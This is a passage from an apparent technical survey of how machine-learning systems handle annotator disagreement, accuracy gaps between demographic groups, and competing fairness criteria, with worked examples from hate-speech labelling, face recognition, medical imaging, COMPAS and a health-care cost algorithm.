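Siththaranjan and colleagues' own method does something similar for reward models by estimating a range of scores for each reply. They tested it on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. Ranking replies by the low end of their estimated range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The method penalises replies that people disagree about, which helps against harmful answers but could also count against information that only a minority needs, such as the advice on grants.

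Another approach, used by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, processes the text with a shared BERT model and adds a small output layer for each annotator. Each label trains the shared model and the layer of the annotator who gave it. For a new comment, the model predicts every annotator's answer, and the developer can take a vote or look at how much the predictions differ.

One model had a separate output for each of the 18 people who had labelled 27,665 posts for hate speech. A vote among its outputs had an F1 score of 59.5 against the majority labels, compared with 57.3 for a model trained directly on those labels, and training took 22.3 minutes instead of 20.5. Eighteen separate models took 158 minutes to train and scored only 53.5, because some annotators had labelled too few posts to train a good model. The spread of the single model's outputs also matched disagreement among annotators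 better than the confidence of the model trained on majority labels did, so a site could use the spread to decide which comments to send to human moderators.

On the Reddit emotion data, the separate outputs did better on two of six emotions with all 82 annotators, and on four of six with the 53 who had labelled more than 1,000 comments. Most differences, however, were no larger than the variation between training runs. The method also has no output for anyone outside the annotator pool, and if the developer combines the outputs by vote, B can still lose.

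Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, leave that final choice to the developer:

1. A model learns to predict each annotator's rating from the comment, the annotator's identity and their recorded characteristics.
2. The developer decides who should fill the seats of a jury, such as six women and six men.
3. The system draws matching annotators at random, predicts their ratings and averages them.
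4. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median result, along with how often the juries differed.

They trained the system on 107,620 comments rated from 0 to 4 by 17,280 people. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given annotators' groups but not their identities had an average error of 0.81, so most of the gain came from using individual identities, in line with Orlikowski and colleagues' results.

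Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries. In the 16 usable designs, the share of non-White jurors was on average 2.9 times that in the dataset. These juries changed 14% of the classifications, so the choice of jury matters, but this does not show that the new decisions were better. In the worked example, an average of 55% of jurors would find the comment offensive if each group had six seats, but 43% would if A had eight seats and B had four. Whoever assigns the seats can therefore decide the outcome. The method also works only if the dataset records the relevant characteristics and has enough people to fill each seat.

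Clustering needs no such records. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) measure how often each pair of annotators agrees on the items both have labelled, then group people who tend to agree, usually into three clusters. They merge the labels within each cluster and train a model with one output per cluster. For one dataset with 11 annotators, the model has three outputs instead of 11, which saves memory and gives each output more labels to learn from.

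They report large gains over majority vote in 40 datasets, mostly in African languages. On hate speech, the average F1 score rose from 61 to 74. But only 15 of the datasets needed clustering, because in the rest every annotator labelled every item and was treated as a separate cluster. Some of the majority-vote models also appear to have failed in training. For tweets in Mozambican Portuguese, 66% of which are neutral, a model that always predicted "neutral" would score about 26.5, the same as the reported majority-vote score. Three other languages in the sentiment data show the same pattern. Across the remaining eight languages, majority vote averaged 52.6 and the two best clustered methods about 48, although some of those models seem to have failed as well.

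The scores also measure agreement with majority labels, so they can't show whether merging preserved minority views. The final label comes from a vote among the clusters, so if two consist of people from A and one of people from B, B is outvoted two to one.

Researchers who want to describe opinion rather than classify comments can estimate each group's average separately. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) have a language model label everything, then correct its estimates with a limited number of human labels. They collect more of these labels from groups for which the model is least accurate. In a test on offensive comments, estimates from GPT-5.2 alone were off by at least 24 percentage points for people aged 50 and over, while the corrected estimate was off by 5.2 points. Choosing the human labels uniformly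 at random did nearly as well for this group (5.6) and better across all age groups (3.9, compared with 6.0), so most of the benefit came from having any human labels, not from how they were chosen.

Chatbots allow a further option, because different users can get different replies. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that a single reward serves an average user who may not exist, and proposes learning individual preferences within shared safety limits. Personalization would suit disagreements about length or formality, but Gârbacea acknowledges that it could trap people in filter bubbles or make them easier to manipulate. It also can't settle decisions that apply to everyone, such as whether a forum deletes a comment.

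### Recording opinions or applying a standard

All these methods assume that disagreement contains information worth keeping. Röttger and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call this the descriptive approach, in which annotators give their own judgement. In the prescriptive approach, annotators apply a written standard, and a label that departs from it is a mistake.

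Some tasks need a standard. A platform that deletes comments should be able to tell users the rule in advance and apply it equally to everyone. If the rule permits reclaimed slurs, an annotator who finds one offensive should still label it as allowed. Once a rule determines the right answer, the premise behind majority vote and Dawid–Skene, that each item has one correct label, becomes reasonable again.

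A standard can also remove disagreement that doesn't come from differences in values. In Khurana and colleagues' example, "Berlin decided ...", annotators may label "Berlin" as a place or as an organisation unless the instructions specify which. But people can read the same rule differently, and Davani and colleagues still found regional differences among annotators who had received a definition. Writing a rule down also doesn't make it neutral, because whoever writes it makes the decision instead of the annotators, though others can at least read the rule and challenge it.

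Dissent that deserves no weight is a problem for the descriptive approach. Carelessness is the easier case. If 10% of annotators click at random between two labels, about 5% of all annotators will call a harmless comment offensive by chance, which will look like a minority opinion in the label distribution. Showing annotators the same comment twice can expose random clickers, because they often contradict themselves. Two random clickers also agree with each other only half of the time, while two people from B agree 82% of the time on the comment in the worked example. Developers can therefore remove much of the carelessness without removing B, as long as they don't filter annotators by agreement with the majority.

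Such checks don't work for prejudice, because prejudiced annotators can be consistent and agree with one another. Suppose 30% of a pool hold racist beliefs and only 20% of them find an anti-Black post offensive, compared with 90% of everyone else. The share of the pool who find it offensive is then 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69%. This is the earlier example with the roles changed, and with enough annotators, a majority vote would override the racist minority as reliably as it overrode B. If most annotators were prejudiced, the majority label would reflect their view.

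A view should therefore not count merely because a minority holds it. There is a better reason to give extra weight to the people a comment targets: they may recognise coded insults that others miss, and they bear the harm if the comment stays up. This reason does not extend to annotators who dismiss the harm because they dislike the group. If the data record the relevant attitudes, developers can act on this distinction with separate outputs or juries, but not with a bare distribution. Recruiting more annotators from targeted groups also exposes them to more abuse, and Muhumuza and colleagues say that developers should at least offer fair pay, clear warnings and mental health support.

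## Why accuracy differs between groups, and when more data help

A model can be less accurate for one group than for another even when everyone accepts the labels. One of three possible causes, and the one people often assume, is that the group with lower accuracy supplied too few training examples. Collecting more examples does little about the other two causes.

### Bias, variance and noise

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's expected error into three parts. The main prediction for an input is the answer most models would give if the same kind of model were trained many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size. The optimal prediction is the best possible answer given the recorded inputs.

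| Part of the error | What goes wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | The main prediction differs from the optimal one, because the model cannot fit the group's pattern | A pooled model gives one answer for two groups with opposite patterns | A richer model, or an input that distinguishes the groups |
| Variance | Predictions depend heavily on which examples happened to be in the training set | A speech recogniser learns a dialect from ten speakers | More examples from the group |
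| Noise | Even the optimal prediction is often wrong | Credit files leave out income paid in cash | Better or additional measurements |

The gap between two groups is then

gap = |(noise_A − noise_B) + (bias_A − bias_B) + (variance_A − variance_B)|

When each answer counts only as right or wrong, the parts are less separate than they look in the formula. Suppose the optimal prediction for some input is wrong 10% of the time, and a retrained model gives that prediction 80% of the time. The expected error is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26%. Variance contributes 20 percentage points and noise only 6, rather than 10, because a model that departs from the optimal prediction is sometimes right by luck.

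Chen and colleagues also proved that if noise differs between two groups, a model can have the same expected error in both only if it uses additional information or has more bias or variance than the best possible model. Suppose a lender sorts credit files into strong and weak. In group A, 90% of people with strong files repay their loans, and 10% of people with weak files do. In group B the figures are 70% and 30%, because many people in B earn cash that the files leave out. The best prediction in both groups is that people with strong files will repay and people with weak files will not. It is wrong for 10% of A and 30% of B, and collecting a million more such files would not lower these error rates.

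The lender could equalise the error rates by reversing a random quarter of its predictions for A. A's error would rise to 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 90% = 30%, and nobody in B would be better off. If records of rent payments made people in B as predictable as people in A, B's error would fall to 10% instead.

Variance, unlike noise, shrinks as examples accumulate. Chen and colleagues describe a group's error with the curve

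error = α · n^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of training examples from the group and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, from noise and any lasting bias. With α = 1.6, β = 0.5 and δ = 6%, the error is 14% at 400 examples, 10% at 1,600 and 8% at 6,400. If the other group's error is 5%, more data could eventually shrink the gap from nine points to one.

They fitted such curves to a model that uses US census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 examples cut the gap between men's and women's false negative rates (the share of high earners the model missed) by 40%. They estimated that with unlimited data, gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 percentage points in false positive rates would remain.

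The model's overall error and the estimated noise were both higher for men, partly because high incomes were more common among them. Outside management, 26% of men and 9% of women earned more than $50,000, so a model that always predicted a low income would have those error rates for the two groups.

A group's size can be a poor guide to how accurate a model is for that group. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients, White patients made up 71% of the data, but the model had its lowest error for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4%. Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates (10.9% and 10.3%), so death rates do not explain why the model's error was much higher for Black patients than for Hispanic patients.

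A gap can also be an accident of one training sample. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 101 models on resampled versions of COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. For about half of the people in the test set, two randomly chosen models would agree less than 70% of the time. For nearly a quarter, the models split almost evenly between the two predictions. After accounting for this arbitrariness, Cooper and colleagues found nearly equal error rates between groups on most of the standard fairness datasets they examined, without applying any method for making the models fairer.

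### Gaps in face and speech recognition

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, made accuracy gaps widely known. It tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) reports that companies responded by collecting more data from the groups concerned, which reduced the errors and often raised overall accuracy. This suggests that the training data were part of the cause, but the companies could have changed their algorithms at the same time.

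Face recognition is a different task, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported that most of the algorithms it tested performed differently across demographic groups.

Software that British police were using in 2025 still had large gaps in accuracy between groups. In tests for the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), testers searched about 180,000 police photographs for matches with 401 volunteers. The software has an adjustable threshold for how similar two faces must be to count as a match. At a threshold of 0.8, when the person was not in the database, it returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. The figure for Black women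 comes from 60 women with several photographs each, so it is less precise than would be expected from the test's 3,914 searches.

At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches, but among people who were in the database, it found 98% of Asian people, 91% of White people and 87% of Black people.

The database held equal numbers of photographs from the three ethnic groups, so an imbalance there can't explain the false matches. The test did not vary the training data, so it can't show whether those data were the cause. The software dates from 2020, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, and its maker has updated it several times since. The Home Office says it has bought a replacement with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. A small test can miss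 a real gap, so how reassuring this is depends on the size of the test.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists under-representation in the training data as one possible cause of differences in false matches between groups. It links the opposite error, failing to recognise the same person in two photographs, mostly to image quality. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or very short people at an angle. Better lighting would address underexposure, but more training photographs might not, because an underexposed face has lost some of the detail that distinguishes it. For the related task of estimating age from a photograph, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that demographic disparities were falling among the newest algorithms.

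The evidence for speech recognition is more limited. *Classist Tools* (2024) tested speech recognition and other language tools on 95,000 utterances from English-language films and television, and found that the tools' performance was associated with the speakers' social class and variety of English. This correlation doesn't show whether class differences in the training data caused the gaps. The speakers were also mostly playing roles, so the gaps may be larger or smaller in ordinary conversation.

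### Gaps in medical imaging

In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) varied the share of men in the training data from 0% to 100%. They built seven training sets of equal size from an archive of skin images and tested the models on sets with equal numbers of men and women. Models trained only or mostly on images of men were better at telling malignant lesions from harmless ones in men.

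The sex gap therefore depends on the training shares, and Raumanns and colleagues conclude that it comes mainly from imbalance. But the shares do not seem to be the whole explanation, because reversing them did not reverse the gap in the standard model. The models did better on men when men made up 75% of the training data, but the standard model did equally well on both sexes when women made up 75% or even 95%.

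Performance gaps between age groups persisted whatever each group's share of the training data. In the training set with the most older patients, about 820 images came from people over 80 and about 120 from people aged 50 or under, yet the models did best on the youngest group. These comparisons are descriptive, since each rests on five repetitions and the researchers ran no significance tests. The researchers also cite a study in which a model for detecting Alzheimer's disease was trained on brain scans from equal numbers of men and women but performed markedly better for women.

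All of these comparisons require someone to have recorded the groups. A model may also fail on a kind of patient nobody thought to record. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, searched for such groups automatically. They had trained a model to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, and used 22,281 X-rays to test it. The search has three steps:

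1. A general-purpose image model turns each X-ray into a list of numbers that summarises its appearance.
2. An algorithm sorts the X-rays into clusters that look similar and received similar predictions from the heart model.
3. The researchers measure the heart model's accuracy in each cluster and check which recorded characteristics are unusually common there.

Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 clusters, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups based on recorded characteristics such as age, race and other illnesses. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the automatic search exposes larger gaps.

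Much of the difference in accuracy comes from one cluster. The heart model predicted an enlarged heart for about 98% of the patients in it, whether or not they had one, so its accuracy of 0.61 there is just the share who had one. The algorithm sorts X-rays partly by the model's own predictions, so a cluster like this is not surprising. Without this cluster, accuracy ranges from 0.76 to 0.92, hardly wider than the range for recorded groups. The share of patients with enlarged hearts also varied widely between clusters, which affects accuracy.

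The share of cases the model detects is more informative. In a cluster with many heavy men, the model found only about 10% of the enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall. A hospital could send such patients' X-rays to a specialist without knowing why the model fails. Another cluster with low accuracy contained many X-rays of people with pacemakers. Retraining the model to prioritize that cluster raised its balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases (the average of its accuracy on patients with and without the condition) from 70.0% to 73.2%. But only 200 test X-rays had pacemaker annotations, so the gain could be due to chance.

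The study did not test whether more training data from any cluster would help, but a lack of data does not easily explain one of the gaps it recorded. The beam passed through the patient from front to back in 16,032 of the test X-rays and from back to front in 2,960. The model found 59% of the enlarged hearts in the rarer view and 46% in the common one. The common view magnifies the heart, which makes its true size harder to judge, so this gap probably comes from noise.

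### When a group's share matters

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied the share of training data for many more groups. They took models already trained on a random part of a dataset and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on new examples. For each characteristic, such as sex, they made 11 fine-tuning sets of the same size, with 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the examples from one of two groups. They fine-tuned nine times with each set, then fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy against its share of the examples.

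Across chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, the slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that accuracy rises by 14 percentage points as the group's share goes from nothing to everything. The table gives some of the detailed results, averaged over the two groups in each pair:

| Data and grouping | Rise in accuracy, whole model retrained (points) | Rise in accuracy, only the last layer retrained (points) |
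|---|---|---|
| Skin images, by source of the image | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Comments, by whether they mention sexual orientation | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Skin images, by sex | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Comments, by whether they mention race | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Chest X-rays, by frontal or side view | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays, by race | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Random groups, all three datasets | −1.0 to 0.8 | −0.1 to 0.1 |

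A chest X-ray model fine-tuned only on men was almost as accurate for women as one fine-tuned only on women, but it had already learned from X-rays of both sexes before fine-tuning. When the researchers trained models from scratch, so that a group with a 0% share was absent from all the training data, the effects were much larger, with slopes about ten times as steep as when they retrained only the last layer.

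Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations for the differences in slope: that a group gains most from extra data if it was rare in the original training data, if the original model did badly on it, or if one label is much more common in it than the other. They conclude that none of these is reliable. Rarity did not correlate significantly with gains in any of the three datasets. Their results do give some support to the second explanation, since groups on which the model started badly gained significantly more in the chest X-rays (a correlation of 0.52) and the comments (0.93), though not in the skin images (0.06). A developer who gives priority to the worst-served group is therefore following a rule that held in two of the three datasets.

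Their own explanation concerns the model's internal representation, the list of numbers a model computes from each input before its last layer produces an answer. If inputs with the same label have similar representations in both groups, what the last layer learns from one group should also work for the other. If the representations differ greatly, the model needs examples from both groups.

They illustrate this with an experiment in which a model classified red and green handwritten digits as odd or even. The model's representations of red and green digits were similar, and changing the share of red digits hardly affected accuracy. The representations of low and high digits were about twice as far apart, and accuracy on either group fell sharply as its share approached zero. At the start, all the groups were equally common and the model was equally accurate on them, so the usual explanations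 could not account for the contrast.

To measure the separation, the researchers use total variation distance. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes, so it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let ε be a distance that the two groups' representations do not exceed for either label. For two models fine-tuned on sets that differ only in the groups' shares, the researchers proved that

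|change in a group's accuracy| ≤ 2ε + |change in overall accuracy|

If the representation is fixed, the last layer only divides representations into a "yes" region and a "no" region. For a given label, the probability that a group's items fall in the "yes" region differs by at most ε from the probability for everyone. Each model's accuracy for the group is therefore within ε of its overall accuracy, and the change in the group's accuracy between two models is within 2ε of the change in overall accuracy. With ε = 0.03 and overall accuracies of 80% and 81%, the group's accuracy can change by at most 7 points.

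The theorem applies only when both models share the same fixed representation, as they do when developers retrain just the last layer. In the experiments, shares mattered least in this setting, with no rise above 2 points. Under the theorem, a large distance allows a large effect but doesn't guarantee one.

The distance is also hard to measure. The researchers calculate it separately for each number in the representation and take the average. Two groups can look alike on each number alone and still be easy to tell apart from combinations of numbers, so a low average does not guarantee a low ε. Small samples, in contrast, make the estimate too high. In the skin images, even random groups appeared to be more than 0.25 apart, which makes the bound at least 50 points, too large to be of much use.

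The evidence beyond the theorem is mostly correlational but fairly consistent. In all three datasets, groups further apart in the representation were more sensitive to their share of the training data, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.93 when the researchers retrained whole models or started from scratch. In two large radiology models, the distances correctly predicted that balancing by X-ray view or procedure would help (by about 3 points) and that balancing by sex or race would do little. In one experiment, the researchers forced the groups' representations closer together, and the effect of shares disappeared. But overall accuracy also fell from 79% to 74%, so the effect may have disappeared because the model was weaker in general.

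### Why other studies favour balance

Rolf and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2021 on five datasets, training models at a fixed total size with different shares of two groups. They describe a group's error with the formula

error_g ≈ σ_g² · n_g^(−p) + τ_g² · n^(−q) + δ_g

where n_g is the number of examples from the group and n is the total. The first term falls as the group's own examples accumulate, the second falls as examples from anyone do, and δ_g remains. Groups differ in which term dominates. In skin images, examples from younger patients seemed to do little for patients aged 55 or over, while examples from older patients helped the younger ones.

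If groups differ only in size, the formula implies that the training set with the best average accuracy has a larger minority share than the population. With p = 1 and a minority of 10%, the best minority share is √0.1/(√0.1 + √0.9) = 25%. The minority counts for less in the average, but it has fewer examples, so each added one reduces its error more. In real data the fitted values differed between groups, so 25% is only an illustration.

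The results of Rolf and colleagues and of Alloula and colleagues conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. In Rolf and colleagues' 2021 experiments, average error changed little over a wide middle range of group shares, but in two of the datasets it rose sharply when one group was almost absent. In the skin images, this happened when older patients made up less than 20% of the training set. Alloula and colleagues found that slopes were about twice as steep near the extremes, where one group made up less than 10% of the data. Adding the first examples of a group therefore usually helps more than further increasing its share until the groups are equal.

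Balancing can do much more when group membership gives the model a shortcut. In Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. A model can score well on average by relying on the background but fail on waterbirds over land. If the training data contain equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background, the background no longer helps predict the label. Most of the groups in Alloula and colleagues' study offered no shortcut this strong.

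How developers balance the data also matters. They can discard examples from the larger groups, repeat examples from the smaller ones, or give the smaller groups more weight. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compared these methods on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrities' faces. The choice greatly affected accuracy for the worst-off group but hardly changed average accuracy. Rolf and colleagues found that extra weight helped most when a group was very rare, but less than having enough examples from the group.

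### Checks before collecting more data

A developer who finds a gap can narrow down its cause before paying for new data:

1. Check that the gap is real. The margin of error should reflect the number of independent people in the test, not the number of records. Retraining the model on resampled data, as Cooper and colleagues did, shows whether the gap persists from one training sample to the next.
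2. Compare false positives and false negatives separately. If an outcome is more common in one group, overall error can differ for that reason alone.
3. Train the model with a quarter, half and all of the group's examples, keeping the other examples the same. If the group's error is still falling, as in the sequence of 14%, 10% and 8%, more examples should help. If the curve is flat, more examples of the same kind probably won't.
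4. If the error is still falling, add the same number of examples from the general population instead. If they help the group just as much, there is no need to single it out. The distance between the groups' representations offers a cheaper first guess, but not a substitute for this comparison.
5. If the curve is flat, try a more flexible model or an input that distinguishes the groups. An improvement on new cases points to bias.
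6. If that fails too, take better measurements for a small sample, such as photographs with proper lighting. Clusters with unusually high error can suggest what to measure.

A small pilot can also help decide how many examples to collect from each group, but the resulting estimates may be unreliable. Rolf and colleagues simulated such a pilot with 2,500 reviews each of history and fantasy books, and used the fitted formula to choose each genre's share of a larger training set. On average, these shares gave a lower error for the worse-off genre than equal or proportional shares did, without raising the overall error. But across ten pilots, the share chosen for one genre in a set of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

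New examples must also come from the people for whom the model performs poorly. In the earlier speech recogniser example, more recordings from older app users would do little for older people who do not use the app. Rolf and colleagues warn, however, that targeting a group for data collection can expose it to more surveillance or bypass its members' consent.

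## Judging and enforcing fairness with such data

People have to decide which gaps between groups are unfair before they try to close them. Researchers usually compare rates between groups, but the same model can be fair by one comparison and unfair by another.

### One model, three criteria

Suppose a bank's model predicts which borrowers will miss a payment next year. It gives each borrower a risk of either 60% or 10%, and the bank flags everyone with 60%. A year later, the bank counts the outcomes for 100 borrowers from each of two groups:

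| Group | Flagged, missed a payment | Flagged, paid | Not flagged, missed a payment | Not flagged, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 24 | 4 | 36 |
| B | 12 | 8 | 8 | 72 |

Demographic parity requires the bank to flag the same share of each group. The bank flagged 60% of A and 20% of B, so the model doesn't meet this requirement.

Equal error rates require both groups to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The model fails this test too. Of the borrowers who paid, the bank had flagged 24 of 60 in A (40%) and 8 of 80 in B (10%), so the false positive rate is higher in A. Of those who missed a payment, it had failed to flag 4 of 40 in A (10%) and 8 of 20 in B (40%), so the false negative rate is higher in B.

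Calibration within groups requires each score to match the actual outcome rate in every group. The model meets this criterion perfectly. Among borrowers with a score of 60%, 36 of 60 in A and 12 of 20 in B missed a payment, which is 60% in both groups. Among those with a score of 10%, 4 of 40 in A and 8 of 80 in B did, which is 10% in both.

### Why a better model would not settle it

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that calibration and equal error rates can hold together only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate (the share of people with the outcome). In the example, the base rates are 40% and 20%.

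The proof is short. For scores, the counterpart of equal error rates is that people who miss a payment have the same average score y in both groups, and people who pay have the same average score x. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so

p = p·y + (1 − p)·x, or (1 − p)·x = p·(1 − y)

Two different values of p can satisfy this with the same x and y only if x = 0 and y = 1. The model must then give a score of 0 to everyone who pays and 1 to everyone who doesn't. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that nearly meeting the criteria requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

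Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a formula for yes/no decisions:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the group with the higher base rate has the higher FPR, unless there are no false positives.

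This explains a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica reported that the score's mistakes were harsher on Black defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that defendants rated high-risk reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Both were right about the data from Broward County, Florida, where the recorded rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White ones. Among those with no recorded reoffence, the score had rated about 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White ones high-risk. Chouldechova calculated that equalising these two rates while keeping the PPV equal would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who did reoffend.

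Groups can have different base rates without violating the i.i.d. assumption, but flawed records can make equal base rates look different. If 60% of each group reoffends, but police catch 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other, the recorded base rates are 48% and 30%. A developer using these records has to choose between fairness criteria that could have been met together if the records were perfect.

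The choice of fairness criterion depends on what the score is for. Chouldechova considers demographic parity suitable for hiring or admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. When a high score leads to a harsher penalty, she would in some cases give up equal PPVs to equalise the error rates, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group. But Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if the same score implies different risks in two groups, decision-makers have an incentive to treat people with that score differently depending on their group.

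### Whose right answers?

An auditor can't calculate error rates or calibration without knowing the right answers, and usually takes them from the gold labels. For example, speakers of a dialect might find 100 comments written in it harmless, while outside annotators mark 20 of them as offensive. If the annotators' labels are used as the gold labels, a classifier that copies them exactly has a measured false positive rate of zero, although the rate is 20% when measured against the speakers' judgement.

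A second classifier that agreed with the speakers would flag nothing, so measured against the gold labels it would miss all 20 comments labeled offensive. An auditor using those labels would therefore recommend the first classifier, which copies the labels and removes a fifth of the speakers' harmless comments. Requiring equal error rates against the same labels wouldn't help, because the first classifier already matches them without error.

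Demographic parity doesn't use labels, so it could reveal that the classifier flags 20% of comments in the dialect and, say, 5% of other comments. But it can't show whether the difference is a mistake. To find that out, someone has to ask the dialect's speakers. Retraining on resampled data wouldn't expose the problem either, because, as Cooper and colleagues note, a model's predictions can be perfectly consistent across training samples and still be wrong.

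### Health costs in place of health needs

The best-documented case of this kind involves money rather than opinions. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm that helps US health systems choose patients for extra care. The study used the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a hospital where those above the 97th percentile of risk automatically qualified for the programme.

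The algorithm predicted the next year's medical costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But the scores understated Black patients' need for care relative to White patients'. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest barriers to getting care, distrust and discrimination as possible reasons for the lower costs.

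To measure the effect, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the cut-off were equally sick in both groups. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which no model could know in advance. Training new models on different labels was a more realistic test. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

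The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It and the researchers then tried a label that combined health and cost, which cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same score as white patients by 84%. New York's regulators told UnitedHealth, the parent company, to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the findings, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York Insurance Regulator to Probe Optum Algorithm for Racial Bias* (2019). The company answered that the score was only one of many elements, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. That knowledge had made little difference at the hospital in the study, where Black patients were 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

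When no better label is available, removing inputs can help. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic version of the hospital's data. One had 150 inputs, including past spending and demographics. The other had only the 128 that described current health, yet at every programme size it found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients. An extra input can lower a model's error on the recorded label while raising it on the outcome that matters. For example, when two patients are equally sick, using past spending favours the one with better access to care.

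### From an average to a guarantee for each group

Suppose the labels are sound and the developer wants the model to work for every group. Ordinary training minimises only the average error. The main alternatives differ in what they minimise and how much data they need. In the table, err_g is the error rate in group g, k is the number of groups, and ε is the tolerated shortfall. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible a family of models is by the largest number of items to which it can assign every possible pattern of yes/no answers.

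| Method | Objective | Information about groups | Approximate number of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Minimise Σ w_g · err_g, with weights the developer chooses | The group of each training record | d/ε² if the records follow the weights, more if they don't |
| Worst-group training (group DRO) | Minimise the largest err_g | The group of each training record | dk/ε² with the best known methods, if each group's number of records is fixed in advance |
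| Multi-distribution learning | Bring the largest err_g within ε of the lowest achievable | A way to draw new records from any chosen group | (d + k)/ε² |
| Multicalibration | Make scores match outcomes in every listed group | Membership of each group, including overlapping ones | ε⁻³, times the logarithm of the number of groups |

Reweighting still minimises an average, so it doesn't guarantee a low error rate for any one group. In the earlier joke example, giving both groups equal weight only moved the high error rate from B to A.

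Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts the weights during training, raising them for whichever group currently has the highest error. For example, one model might have error rates of 3% in a group that makes up 95% of the population and 43% in the other 5%, while a second has 8% and 20%. Ordinary training favours the first model because its average error is 5%, compared with 8.6% for the second. Group DRO favours the second because the error in its worst-served group is 20% instead of 43%.

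The objective can also depend entirely on the error of a group that no model could serve well. In the earlier lending example, the best possible error was 10% for A and 30% for B. Once B's error is 30%, lowering A's error from 30% to 10% does not improve the objective. Comparing each group's error with the best achievable for that group avoids this problem, but the developer then has to estimate that best error.

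Multi-distribution learning has the same worst-group goal but lets the developer decide what to collect next. The developer typically trains a model on a mixture of the groups, tests it on fresh records from each, and gives the groups with high error a larger share of the next mixture. The final predictor can be a majority vote among the models from all rounds. With d = 100, ten groups and ε = 0.05, a fixed plan needs about 400,000 records and an adaptive one 44,000, compared with 40,000 for a single group. These figures omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they are useful mainly as ratios.

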